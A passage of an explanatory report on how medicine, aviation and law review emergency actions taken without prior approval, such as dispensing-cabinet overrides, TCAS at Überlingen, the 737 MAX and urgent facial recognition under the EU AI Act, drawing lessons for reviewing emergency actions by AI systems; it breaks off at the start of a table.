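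The board doesn't approve the use afterwards either. Under the University of Utah IRB's *SOP 506*, the chair or a deputy uses a checklist to compare the report with the FDA's requirements. If the use meets them, the board sends a letter, which doctors should not take as approval. Otherwise, the case goes to a full meeting. When WCG considers a use appropriate, it likewise acknowledges the use without approving it, and it says that it rarely disagrees. The rarity of disagreement doesn't show whether doctors seldom misuse the exception or boards hesitate to criticise a colleague who was trying to save a life.

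A reviewer can still influence what happens next. If the treatment is a course of doses, an objection may come in time to affect the remaining ones. The board can also require a proper research plan before anyone at the hospital uses the product again. But according to Columbia University's *Emergency Use*, the FDA will not refuse a second emergency use merely because there was no time for prior review, as long as the doctor also reports that use within five working days. The board can also restrict how doctors use the results. The University of Utah IRB, for example, forbids them to report data from an emergency use as though they came from planned research.

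The FDA requires much more beforehand for emergencies that researchers can foresee. Section 50.24 covers planned studies of patients who will be unable to consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. The IRB must approve the whole study in advance, and the researchers must consult the patients' communities and publish their plans. They must also use scientific evidence to define how long the treatment can still work, and commit to trying to reach a representative of each patient within that time. An independent committee monitors the data. Afterwards, the patient or family must be told as soon as feasible what happened and that the patient can leave the study.

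An AI system sold for emergencies is more like such a study than like a doctor facing an unexpected emergency. Its maker and customers know that it will act without approval, roughly how often, and on whom, so repeated actions such as automatic isolation can't fairly be called unforeseen exceptions. The maker and customers also have time to get the whole class of actions approved and to measure how long each kind can wait.

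### Medicine cabinets and the override button

Many hospital wards keep their drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a set of locked drawers controlled by a computer. Normally a nurse can take out a drug only after a doctor has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked the order. In an emergency, the nurse can press override and take a drug without waiting for the pharmacist's check. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to review afterwards whether overrides were appropriate, according to a report in the trade magazine Drug Topics on a toolkit for such reviews.

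In *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, Miller, Shah and colleagues examined all 59 overrides at a psychiatric hospital in Nashville over three months of 2006. They compared each drug with the patient's symptoms and the doctor's order, and judged 50 overrides appropriate. The other nine involved errors, including three drugs with no documented order, two wrong drugs and two wrong doses. In six cases nobody had recorded why the patient needed the drug, so the reviewers could not assess its use. Some of these six may be among the 50 judged appropriate, since the 50 and the nine errors account for all 59 overrides.

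The nurses also skipped barcode scans more often during overrides. They normally scanned the barcodes on the drug and on the patient's wristband 97 per cent of the time, but during overrides they scanned 63 per cent of the drugs and 58 per cent of the wristbands. So patients who missed the pharmacist's check were also less likely to get the scan that might have caught a mistake. The hospital had a pharmacist on duty day and night, but a violently agitated patient might not have been able to wait even for a quick check.

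In *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, Said, Joosub and colleagues (2024) reviewed 664 overrides at a Saudi hospital and found much worse record-keeping. Only three of the 664 met every standard. A third had no doctor's order, nearly another third relied on undocumented spoken orders, and 11 per cent were for non-urgent orders. About 5 per cent contained errors that had gone unrecognised. A manager could not have seen these problems from the override rate alone, which was 1.9 per cent, well within the hospital's target of below 5 per cent.

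These failures vary in seriousness. A missing order may mean that a nurse acted without authority, or that a doctor shouted an instruction during a resuscitation and forgot to write it down. The study is therefore stronger evidence of poor records than of unnecessary overrides. But a reviewer needs the record to tell the two apart, and staff could have completed it once the patient was safe.

Timing is a more direct test of whether an override was necessary. In the emergency department of one children's hospital, pharmacists verified orders an average of four minutes before nurses gave the drugs they had taken by override. In most of these cases, the nurse could apparently have waited for the check without delaying treatment. Analysts could run the same test on automatic isolations.

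Nurses override dispensing cabinets partly for reasons that have little to do with emergencies. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* reports that queues at the cabinet and confusion over which overrides the hospital permits both encourage overriding. Telling nurses to stop would not shorten the queues.

### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a patient waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville felt claustrophobic, and a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it at 2:49. A nurse could not find the drug under the patient's name and switched to override. The nurse typed VE, chose the first drug on the list and at 2:59 took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

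The nurse gave the injection and left without monitoring the patient. Control room staff had a camera, but its picture was not sharp enough to show whether the patient was breathing. A technician later guessed that about half an hour passed before a hospital porter found the patient unresponsive. Doctors restarted the heart, but the patient died early the next morning. A second nurse discovered the mistake by looking at the leftover vial.

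There was no emergency, and the pharmacist had already approved the right drug ten minutes before the nurse used the override to take the wrong one. A later check of the day's overrides might have found the error, but too late to save the patient. The patient might have survived if someone at the bedside had noticed that the breathing had stopped.

*Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (Nashville Medical News, 2018) reports that the hospital said it had reviewed the event when it happened. The hospital dismissed the nurse in January 2018. Government inspectors did not arrive until October, after a complaint, and found that the hospital had broken the law by not reporting the death to the state health department. The case therefore had only an internal review for ten months. In 2022, a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge imposed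 probation.

*Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), from CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, includes Vanderbilt's response to the inspectors. The hospital did not concede their findings, but it rewrote its policies on moving patients, giving drugs and monitoring patients after high-risk medication. It barred nurses and certain other clinical staff from starting a shift after 3 December until they had completed training on the changes and a test. Senior nurses were to oversee weekly checks of five randomly chosen patient records from each unit for three months. CMS accepted the plan on 29 November.

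### What hospitals change afterwards

Critics often complain that hospital incident reviews end in new wording and more training, and much of Vanderbilt's plan fits that description. These measures address a real gap, since the old policies did not specify how to monitor a patient after such an injection, but they work only if a busy nurse remembers and follows them. Changes to the cabinet depend less on memory. After the review by Miller and colleagues, the Nashville psychiatric hospital made nurses enter a reason before taking a drug by override and reduced the number of drugs available that way, so nurses could no longer take one of the removed drugs by mistake during an override.

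Even so, neither hospital demonstrated that its changes protected patients. Miller and colleagues describe the new rules but report no second count of errors. Vanderbilt checked weekly whether staff followed and documented the new procedures, but even perfect compliance would not show that the rate of harm had fallen. The best evidence in medicine that changing an emergency rule improves outcomes comes from the ICD trials, in which researchers gave different patients different settings and counted the deaths.

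Defenders of incident review can fairly reply that few hospitals could run such a test. A fatal mix-up of two drugs may happen only once in many years at a given hospital, so a year without another one doesn't show that the new policy works. A more drastic change can also cause harm. Lorazepam, the drug that nurses in the psychiatric hospital most often took by override, calms severe agitation and stops seizures. If the hospital removed it from the override list to prevent errors, the next patient with a seizure would have to wait for a pharmacist. Training may then be the better choice, even though it is the weaker safeguard.

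Review also has a purpose when nothing can be measured. The family is owed an explanation whether or not the hospital changes a policy, and other hospitals can learn from a rare error before they make it themselves. Both depend on staff admitting what they did. The Vanderbilt nurse told the doctor about the mistake the same day, before any inspector had asked, but the nurse's later conviction gives others in that position a reason to stay silent.

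## How does aviation review emergency actions by pilots and machines?

### The pilot's emergency authority

The US federal aviation regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, section 91.3) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how it flies. If an emergency in flight requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general operating and flight rules. The pilot must then send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

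The rule limits this wide power to what the emergency requires. If smoke fills the cockpit, the rule lets the pilot descend at once without a controller's permission, but it probably wouldn't cover flying past a suitable airport to make an otherwise forbidden landing at one the airline prefers. Since the FAA may ask for a report, the pilot has to be able to explain why the emergency required each deviation.

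The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, also requires a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance in an emergency to tell the controller as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. The controller needs this information to keep other aircraft out of the way. The amended clearance also works much like ratification, because it allows the aircraft to continue on its new course or at its new altitude. The written report comes later and concerns whether the pilot was right to deviate.

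The FAA asks for less paperwork than the Food and Drug Administration, which requires documents after every emergency use of an unapproved treatment. The FAA can ask for less partly because a pilot's deviation is hard to hide from controllers, who have radar and recorded radio. An organisation that reviewed its AI system's emergency actions only on request would need an equally reliable way to notice them.

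The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives a drone's remote pilot in command the same power and the same duty to report, even though the drone may steer itself for much of a flight.

### When the pilot must follow the machine

Pilots have much less discretion when their aircraft is about to hit another. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance, direction and altitude from the replies. Every second, it recalculates the time until each aircraft comes closest. It doesn't depend on air traffic control or ground equipment.

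*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes how TCAS warned crews at the time. Above about 20,000 feet, it issued a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the closest approach, announcing "traffic, traffic", and the crew started looking for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it issued a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft had TCAS, the two computers coordinated so that one crew heard "climb" and the other "descend". The pilot had to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

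TCAS selects the manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out without asking a controller first. There is too little time to ask, and the other crew is relying on the opposite manoeuvre. A pilot who descends after an instruction to climb may fly into the other aircraft's escape route. BFU accepts in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but argues that in this situation the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS; the controller may know even less.

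Once the manoeuvre has begun, the crew reports it by radio. International guidance at the time already told controllers not to interfere with the aircraft's path until the conflict was over. The Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes aviation safety, cites guidance that a crew that ignores a resolution advisory takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. The same guidance encourages crews to report such events through mandatory and voluntary channels. In the United States, the aircraft's operator must also notify accident investigators if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and following the advisory was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision.

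### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss company controlled the airspace from Zurich. One of its two controllers had gone to rest. The other was working at two screens while technicians modified the system, and noticed the conflict too late. The table shows the last 50 seconds before the collision, in Universal Time.

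| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the Boeing crew of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
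| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb, but they kept descending. The copilot questioned this twice. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, believed the danger was over and turned to another flight.

The Boeing crew radioed their report 23 seconds after the instruction to descend. If they had needed permission first, they would have used nearly two-thirds of the available time on a call that nobody heard.

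TCAS had worked as designed. Specialists at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, ran simulations for the investigation and found that the two initial instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

But the Tupolev crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, had left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict.

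That freedom resembles the emergency authority in section 91.3. It works well for an engine fire, where the crew usually know most about the danger and no other crew's escape depends on what they do. But when two aircraft are closing on each other, one pilot's judgement can defeat the other's attempt to avoid a collision. For the same reason, if two AI systems respond to the same emergency, separate sensible decisions may not be enough.

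On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller told them, unless doing so was too dangerous. When BFU published its final report in May 2004, it was still asking ICAO to make the rules uniform and unambiguous.

### Correcting the software

The investigation also dealt with a weakness in TCAS itself. The version in use, 7.0, could reverse an instruction if one crew did the opposite of what it said. At Überlingen, a reversal would have told the Boeing crew to climb while the Tupolev descended. But the software would reverse only if several conditions were met:

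- At least nine seconds had passed since the first instruction, and at least four remained before the predicted collision.
- The new direction promised a wider gap than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The last condition required the Tupolev to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing. The two aircraft descended at nearly the same height, so the system issued no reversal. The designers had included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which they feared would make pilots distrust the system.

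Engineers already knew about the problem and had developed a proposal to correct the reversal logic in 2000, according to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004). BFU reports that EUROCONTROL simulated the collision with this change and found that TCAS would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if the Boeing crew had followed it. EUROCONTROL's pilot briefing *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the flaw as a contributory factor both at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan, in which two aircraft almost collided.

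The correction took many more years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) recounts that a revised proposal followed in 2004. The laboratory and an FAA test centre stress-tested its logic in simulations. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, also titled *TCAS II version 7.1*, reports that American and European standards bodies approved the new version in June and September 2008. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) made it compulsory from March 2012, but gave aircraft that already had certificates until December 2015. Europe's deadline for older aircraft therefore came more than 13 years after the collision and 15 years after engineers developed the first correction.

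Some of this delay was justified because a badly timed reversal could cause a collision, so the new logic needed thorough testing. The seven years between the approval of the standard and the final deadline are harder to defend. The European Commission wanted all aircraft to have the new version as soon as practically possible, but said industry needed a realistic time to adapt, given the availability of equipment.

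It was still sensible to leave version 7.0 switched on in the meantime, because it protected crews in most encounters. Requiring crews to obey TCAS also reduced the need for reversals, but this could not help if the other aircraft had no TCAS or its crew failed to respond.

Version 7.1 also fixed a problem that analysts had found by monitoring TCAS in everyday use. When crews heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust", they were supposed to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) reports that crews frequently manoeuvred the wrong way by mistake. In the new version, the instruction is "level off", as the FAA explains in its introduction to the system. Because many crews had made the same mistake, an unclear instruction was the more likely cause, but a reviewer who saw only one such event might have blamed the pilot.

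### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

TCAS gives pilots instructions, but the Boeing 737 MAX had software that moved the controls itself. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when the one sensor it relied on indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had not told airline pilots that it existed.

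On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in very similar circumstances, killing 157. The most detailed account of the months between the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and harshly criticize both Boeing and the FAA, but they rely largely on internal documents and interviews.

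According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, soon after the first crash. The directive reminded pilots how to respond if the controls on the aircraft's tail moved without their command. The FAA later said that when it issued the directive, it had already decided Boeing would have to redesign MCAS.

On 3 December, FAA staff finished estimating the risk if Boeing did not correct MCAS. The House committee reports that, even with the directive in force, the staff predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

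The FAA nevertheless let the fleet keep flying. It believed the directive was enough for the time being, and it expected the corrected software by July 2019. Its head of aviation safety later told the committee's staff that pilots were "part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. The FAA's administrator also defended the decision by saying that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. But he later wrote that the agency knew after that crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

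The fleet's small size may also have made the immediate risk seem low. By March 2019 there were 387 of these aircraft. If risk rises in proportion to the number of aircraft, one crash every two years among 4,800 equals one every 25 years among 387. On that rough calculation, which is not the FAA's, the chance of another crash in the seven months before the expected correction was about 2 per cent.

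However, the FAA's estimate assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly, which the House committee considers far too optimistic. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, whereas FAA guidance allowed four seconds to recognise and react to this kind of fault. This was a reason to test more pilots before relying on the assumption, though one slow response doesn't establish a failure rate. If one pilot in ten failed, the same method would predict ten times as many crashes, and the chance of a crash before July would be around 20 per cent.

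The first crash was also evidence that the estimate was too low. It happened only 17 months after the 737 MAX entered service, when even fewer of the aircraft were flying. The directive was meant to improve pilots' chances after that crash, but it did not tell them how MCAS worked. Boeing told its customers about MCAS a few days after the directive.

Boeing and the FAA also reviewed how MCAS had been certified. In a presentation on 17 December 2018, Boeing acknowledged that it had not analysed certain failures involving wrong sensor data, but concluded that it had not violated any process. In early 2019, the FAA found no breach of its regulations. These reviews checked whether Boeing had followed the rules, which did not settle whether the aircraft was safe to fly. In February, less than a month before the second crash, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders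 as a "one-off".

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after that crash, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019), a news summary from the American aerospace engineers' society. Grounding it in December would have been expensive but, unlike switching off TCAS, would not have deprived anyone of a safety system they needed. The case for suspending a system during a review is stronger when people lose little protection without it. The expected number of repeat errors also matters, and depends on how often the system acts and how long the correction takes. If security software isolates too many computers, a company might switch off automatic isolation only for the group of machines where the errors occur and put an analyst on shift to watch them.

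### What makes accident investigations work

The Überlingen investigation had several strengths that the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX lacked. BFU did not run the airlines or the control centre, and it had not built or approved TCAS. Switzerland, Russia, Bahrain and the United States also took part, and BFU published dissenting statements in an appendix. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, so it was assessing the consequences of its own decision.

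Even BFU was not fully independent. It relied on EUROCONTROL, which had played a large part in developing and introducing TCAS in Europe, to analyse how the system had behaved. EUROCONTROL's specialists used three sources of data and two different analysis tools, which made a mistake less likely to go unnoticed.

Investigators also need records that survive the accident. At Überlingen, they reconstructed events from both aircraft's flight data and cockpit voice recorders, stored TCAS data, radar tracks and radio recordings. Pilots might object to being recorded if cockpit voice recordings could be used freely, so international rules restrict their use outside an investigation, though the authorities can allow exceptions.

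The records from the control room were poorer. Nothing had recorded background conversation at the controller's desk, so BFU recommended equipment that would. It also recommended recording exactly what each controller's screen showed. Without that record, reviewers can easily criticise someone for missing a warning that never appeared on the screen. Proposals for AI incident records could usefully include the same requirement.

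German law forbids investigators from assigning blame or liability. Their sole aim is to prevent future accidents. The BFU still described people's mistakes, including the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. But it also examined why those mistakes were possible, and found that managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

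In an earlier incident, in May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone. Swiss investigators attributed it partly to an error of judgement, but also noted that there had been no second controller to help. The company talked to the controller for half an hour, kept no record of the conversation, and added a scale to its radar screens to make distances easier to judge. It still allowed controllers to work alone. On the night of the collision, the technical work had also made the scale unavailable.

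In July 2003, ten months before its final report, BFU recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times. Investigators can make such interim recommendations once they are confident about one danger, even if they cannot yet explain the whole accident. Someone else has to carry out the recommendations, so BFU addressed this one to the Swiss aviation regulator.

Accidents are too rare to reveal every danger, so aviation also collects reports from people who notice a problem or make a mistake without causing an accident. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

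Reports help only if someone acts on them. In October 2001, the Swiss company published a safety policy that mentioned a possible scheme for reporting problems confidentially and without punishment. Such a scheme might have revealed other problems, but the managers already knew that controllers worked alone at night. A report about that practice would have achieved more if it had gone to someone outside the company who could demand a change.

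### Does protection from blame weaken accountability?

A family who lost someone at Überlingen might reasonably object to an investigation that refuses to blame anyone. BFU lists tolerating lone night shifts as a cause of the collision, but attributes it to "management and quality assurance". If managers expect nothing worse than written criticism of their department, they may have less reason to pay for a second controller.

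Defenders of the system can reply that it leaves blame to other bodies. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the collision. After the 737 MAX crashes, the House committee questioned senior people at Boeing and the FAA and openly criticised their decisions. But the FAA refused to answer or to release its internal messages about the risk estimate, so the committee could not find out who in the agency's leadership had known about it. A harsher accident report would not have solved that failure of accountability.

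Protection from blame can also help investigators find out what happened. The Zurich controller gave four interviews, and BFU describes the controller's statements as an essential basis for its analysis of events in the control room. A witness who feared being punished for their answers might have said much less.

But separating the two processes only partly removes that fear. Prosecutors can read a published accident report, and controllers know that colleagues have been convicted. Like the Vanderbilt nurse's conviction, the risk of prosecution may discourage people from speaking openly, even if the investigators will not punish them.

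There is also little reason to extend the protection to an organisation that hides what it knows. Boeing noted the test pilot's slow response in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. Punishing a company for withholding a test result helps investigators because it gives other companies a reason to disclose theirs.

The same distinction would suit emergency AI systems. Fear of punishment might stop the engineer who set the software's threshold from reporting a mistake, or the company that sells it from reporting a failed test, even though the software's log would be unaffected. A review could protect an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake and still penalise a company that conceals its test results.

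## How does the law let officials act first and seek approval afterwards?

Police and intelligence officers also sometimes have to act before anyone can authorise them. Controllers can see on radar when a pilot leaves an assigned altitude, but people under covert surveillance usually don't know about it and so can't complain. Laws on emergency surveillance therefore generally require the agency itself to ask a judge or another authority to approve what it has started.

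### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The EU's AI Act bans police from using it in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or finding someone suspected of a serious crime. Even in these cases, police normally need prior authorisation for each use under Article 5(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

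In "a duly justified situation of urgency", the police may begin without it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The police start the system and restrict its use to the absolute minimum necessary.
2. They request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest.
3. The court or authority decides.
4. If it refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs.

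The 24 hours are a deadline for the request. Article 5(3) sets none for the decision, so the review window can be much longer than a day. Suppose police looking for a kidnapped child switch on cameras at a railway station at six on Friday evening. They apply at five on Saturday afternoon, and a judge refuses at noon on Sunday. The system has then run for 42 hours. If it scans 2,000 faces an hour and wrongly matches one in 10,000, it has scanned 84,000 faces and produced about eight wrong matches. If the police had applied after one hour and the judge had taken just as long to decide, there would have been about four. (These rates are invented.)

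### When authorisation is impossible to obtain

Under *Recital 35* of the Act's preamble, police may use the system without prior authorisation only if the need is so urgent that obtaining authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". They must also give reasons for not having asked earlier.

Suppose a witness sees the kidnapper take the child into the station at six, trains leave every few minutes, and the duty judge needs an hour. The police cannot get authorisation in time. But if they had known since morning that the kidnapper planned to catch a six o'clock train, they could have asked the judge at lunchtime. The danger to the child at six is the same in both cases, but in the second the police are partly responsible for the lack of time. A judge who looked only at the danger would miss this, so the reasons for the delay matter.

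The test is harder to apply if the country has no judge on duty at night. A police officer cannot get an authorisation then, but it is less clear that getting one is objectively impossible, because the government could pay for a duty judge. If courts accepted the lack of a duty judge as sufficient, a government could widen its emergency power by reducing the hours when judges are available.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them as an article does. Even so, a Czech court explicitly relied on Recital 35 in the first decision on this part of the Act, according to *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (Preuss, 2026).

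### What deletion cannot undo

Deletion works well for the thousands of people whom the system scanned without finding a match, because nobody can then use the scans to trace where they went. It does much less for the eight people whom the system wrongly matched. Police may have questioned them in front of their colleagues, or arrested them and held them overnight, and deleting the match doesn't undo that.

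A correct match can also have lasting effects. Officers who followed a suspect home from the station will still know the address after deleting the match. Article 5(3) contains no rule on evidence they find by following up a match, such as stolen goods in the suspect's flat, so national law presumably determines whether a court may use that evidence.

The duty to delete covers the images the system itself captured and the results it produced, but under Recital 35 it doesn't cover material that the police legally acquired under another law. If the station's ordinary security cameras lawfully recorded the same crowd, the police may be able to keep that footage.

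Recital 35 also contains a safeguard that applies before any judge is involved. Nobody should take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the system's output. An officer therefore needs more than the output to make an arrest, such as a check of the person's identity. This could protect a wrongly matched passer-by better than deletion, which comes after the arrest.

Deletion can even harm someone who wants to complain. A woman the police wrongly stopped would need to know which photograph the system matched with her face, and how closely. Those details are results of the use, so the police must delete them if approval is refused. Deleting them protects other people's privacy but also destroys part of the action record. A country can reduce this problem by making the police keep a separate account of what they did and why.

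### Which countries have adopted the power

Each EU country decides whether to let its police use live facial recognition, and has to pass its own rules if it does. Sweden's took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, but in urgent cases they can start without one and apply within 24 hours.

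The Swedish act, *SFS 2026:806* (2026) in the official statute series, lets the police start without a permit when there is danger in delay. That sounds easier to satisfy than Recital 35, under which authorisation must have been impossible to seek beforehand. Police who had wasted the whole day could still point to danger in delay at six o'clock, even though they could have asked earlier. Much will depend on how strictly prosecutors and courts read the Swedish wording. The act does require the police to document the use and their reasons for starting without a permit, which gives a reviewer something to test and might later help a person who complains.

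In Sweden, the prosecutor must revoke a permit immediately if the grounds for it disappear, for instance because the police have found the child. The police must tell the prosecutor at once about anything that might justify revoking it. But a prosecutor may also be responsible for the investigation in which the search is used, and would then be a less detached reviewer than a judge.

The Swedish law is so new that there is little experience of it in practice. In August, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) relayed a local radio report that police in Malmö would be using real-time AI facial recognition by autumn. No figures on urgent starts appear to be available yet.

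Italy and Germany are following. An Italian decree now in force limits live facial recognition in public places to preventing specific threats and searching for missing persons, according to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk to basic rights*. German lawmakers have approved live facial recognition for the federal police, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

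In the Czech case, the High Court in Prague authorised facial recognition at the city's airport in advance. Police had used it there for years but suspended it in August 2025 after the law changed. *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*, on the Czech site danovky.cz, reports that the system's administrator applied in December 2025, and it calls the court's decision the first practical application of Article 5. The court ruled before the end of the year, so approval took a month at most.

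The court accepted that the system interferes with travellers' privacy but found this proportionate because the cameras cover selected busy places, few people can see the results, and more physical checks would be more intrusive. *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), on the legal site epravo.cz, reports that the court regarded the time limit as the key safeguard against permanent, routine use. The exact duration is secret, but Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) puts the maximum at 12 months. The system was running again by May 2026, according to EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club's plan to install facial recognition* (2026), a guest article by a Czech digital rights group that had campaigned against the system.

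With this permit, the airport doesn't need the urgent procedure when a wanted person walks through the departure hall, because the court has already approved the system's limits for a class of future matches. An ethics board does much the same when it approves a study of cardiac arrest patients before the first one arrives. However, Recital 35 calls for "express and specific authorisation" of each use, and it is debatable whether months of scanning against a police database count as a single use.

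The permit also exposes far more people than an urgent search. The airport's cameras can scan travellers for up to a year, whereas police who start an urgent search for one child might scan a station for two days and then have to stop. Someone mainly worried about mass surveillance could reasonably prefer the urgent search, even though a judge rules on it only after it has started.

### Searches of recorded footage

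The AI Act treats recordings less strictly than live footage. Under Article 26(10), police who use facial recognition on existing footage to find a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They don't need authorisation to make a first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

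The 48-hour option doesn't depend on urgency. An officer may search a week-old recording before seeking approval, even when a judge is immediately available. The usual argument for acting first, that waiting would let harm happen, doesn't apply in such a case. A defender could say that recordings allow police to follow fewer people in real time and that a two-day limit keeps the review close to the search. Those arguments may justify a lighter rule, but only on grounds of convenience.

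This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to biometric systems. National laws can be stricter in the meantime. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that a draft of the Italian decree gave police 24 hours after switching on such a system to ask the public prosecutor for authorisation.

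The line between live recognition and searching recordings matters because the rules for each differ so much. The campaign network EDRi argues in *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* that a system Hungary describes as searching recordings is really live, because it can automatically identify people in newly made images through a direct connection to a forensic institute. If a short pause turned a live search into a search of recordings, police could avoid showing that prior authorisation was impossible. The Act tries to prevent this by counting identification after a short, limited delay as live.

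### Urgent surveillance in Britain and the United States

Britain has a longer record of asking judges to approve urgent surveillance afterwards. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, agencies need a warrant to intercept someone's communications or to hack into a phone or computer, which the law calls equipment interference. Normally, a minister or senior police officer decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the warrant takes effect at once and the Judicial Commissioner has a short statutory period to approve or refuse it, whereas Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the judge.

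If the Judicial Commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The Commissioner may then order it to destroy the material, or let it keep some under conditions. This is more flexible than the EU's automatic deletion. For example, if an agency intercepted the wrong person's calls and that person later brought a claim, the Commissioner could have the agency preserve the recordings for the claim and forbid any other use. But the Commissioner could also let an agency keep useful intelligence that it should never have collected.

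In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General authorise emergency surveillance before the special court for such cases has issued an order. The government must then apply to the court within a fixed time. If the court refuses, the surveillance ends, and the government may not introduce the information it obtained as evidence or otherwise disclose it. If the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm, however, the government may still use it with the Attorney General's approval, for example to warn people about a bombing that agents overheard being planned.

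All three laws end the surveillance if approval is refused, but they differ in how they protect people from the material already collected. The EU rule requires its deletion, the British law lets the judge decide what happens to it, and the American law mainly restricts its use. Under all three, agents can still remember the conversations they heard.

British law makes it harder to act first in some cases. Agencies need a judge's approval before they use communications data, such as a list of calls, to identify a journalist's source, unless there is an imminent threat to life. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that oversees these powers, records 11 such applications in 2024, two of them urgent and none refused. In one case, an anonymous caller had told a journalist where to find an explosive device, and a judge approved the investigators'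 application to trace the call. The rule makes sense because a later ruling cannot make a source anonymous again once the police have learned their name.

### How often judges refuse

IPCO publishes how many warrants its judges considered, how many they refused, and how many of the approved ones were urgent. The table gives the figures for targeted warrants in 2024.

| Type of warrant | Considered | Refused | Approved | Urgent, among those approved |
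|---|---|---|---|---|
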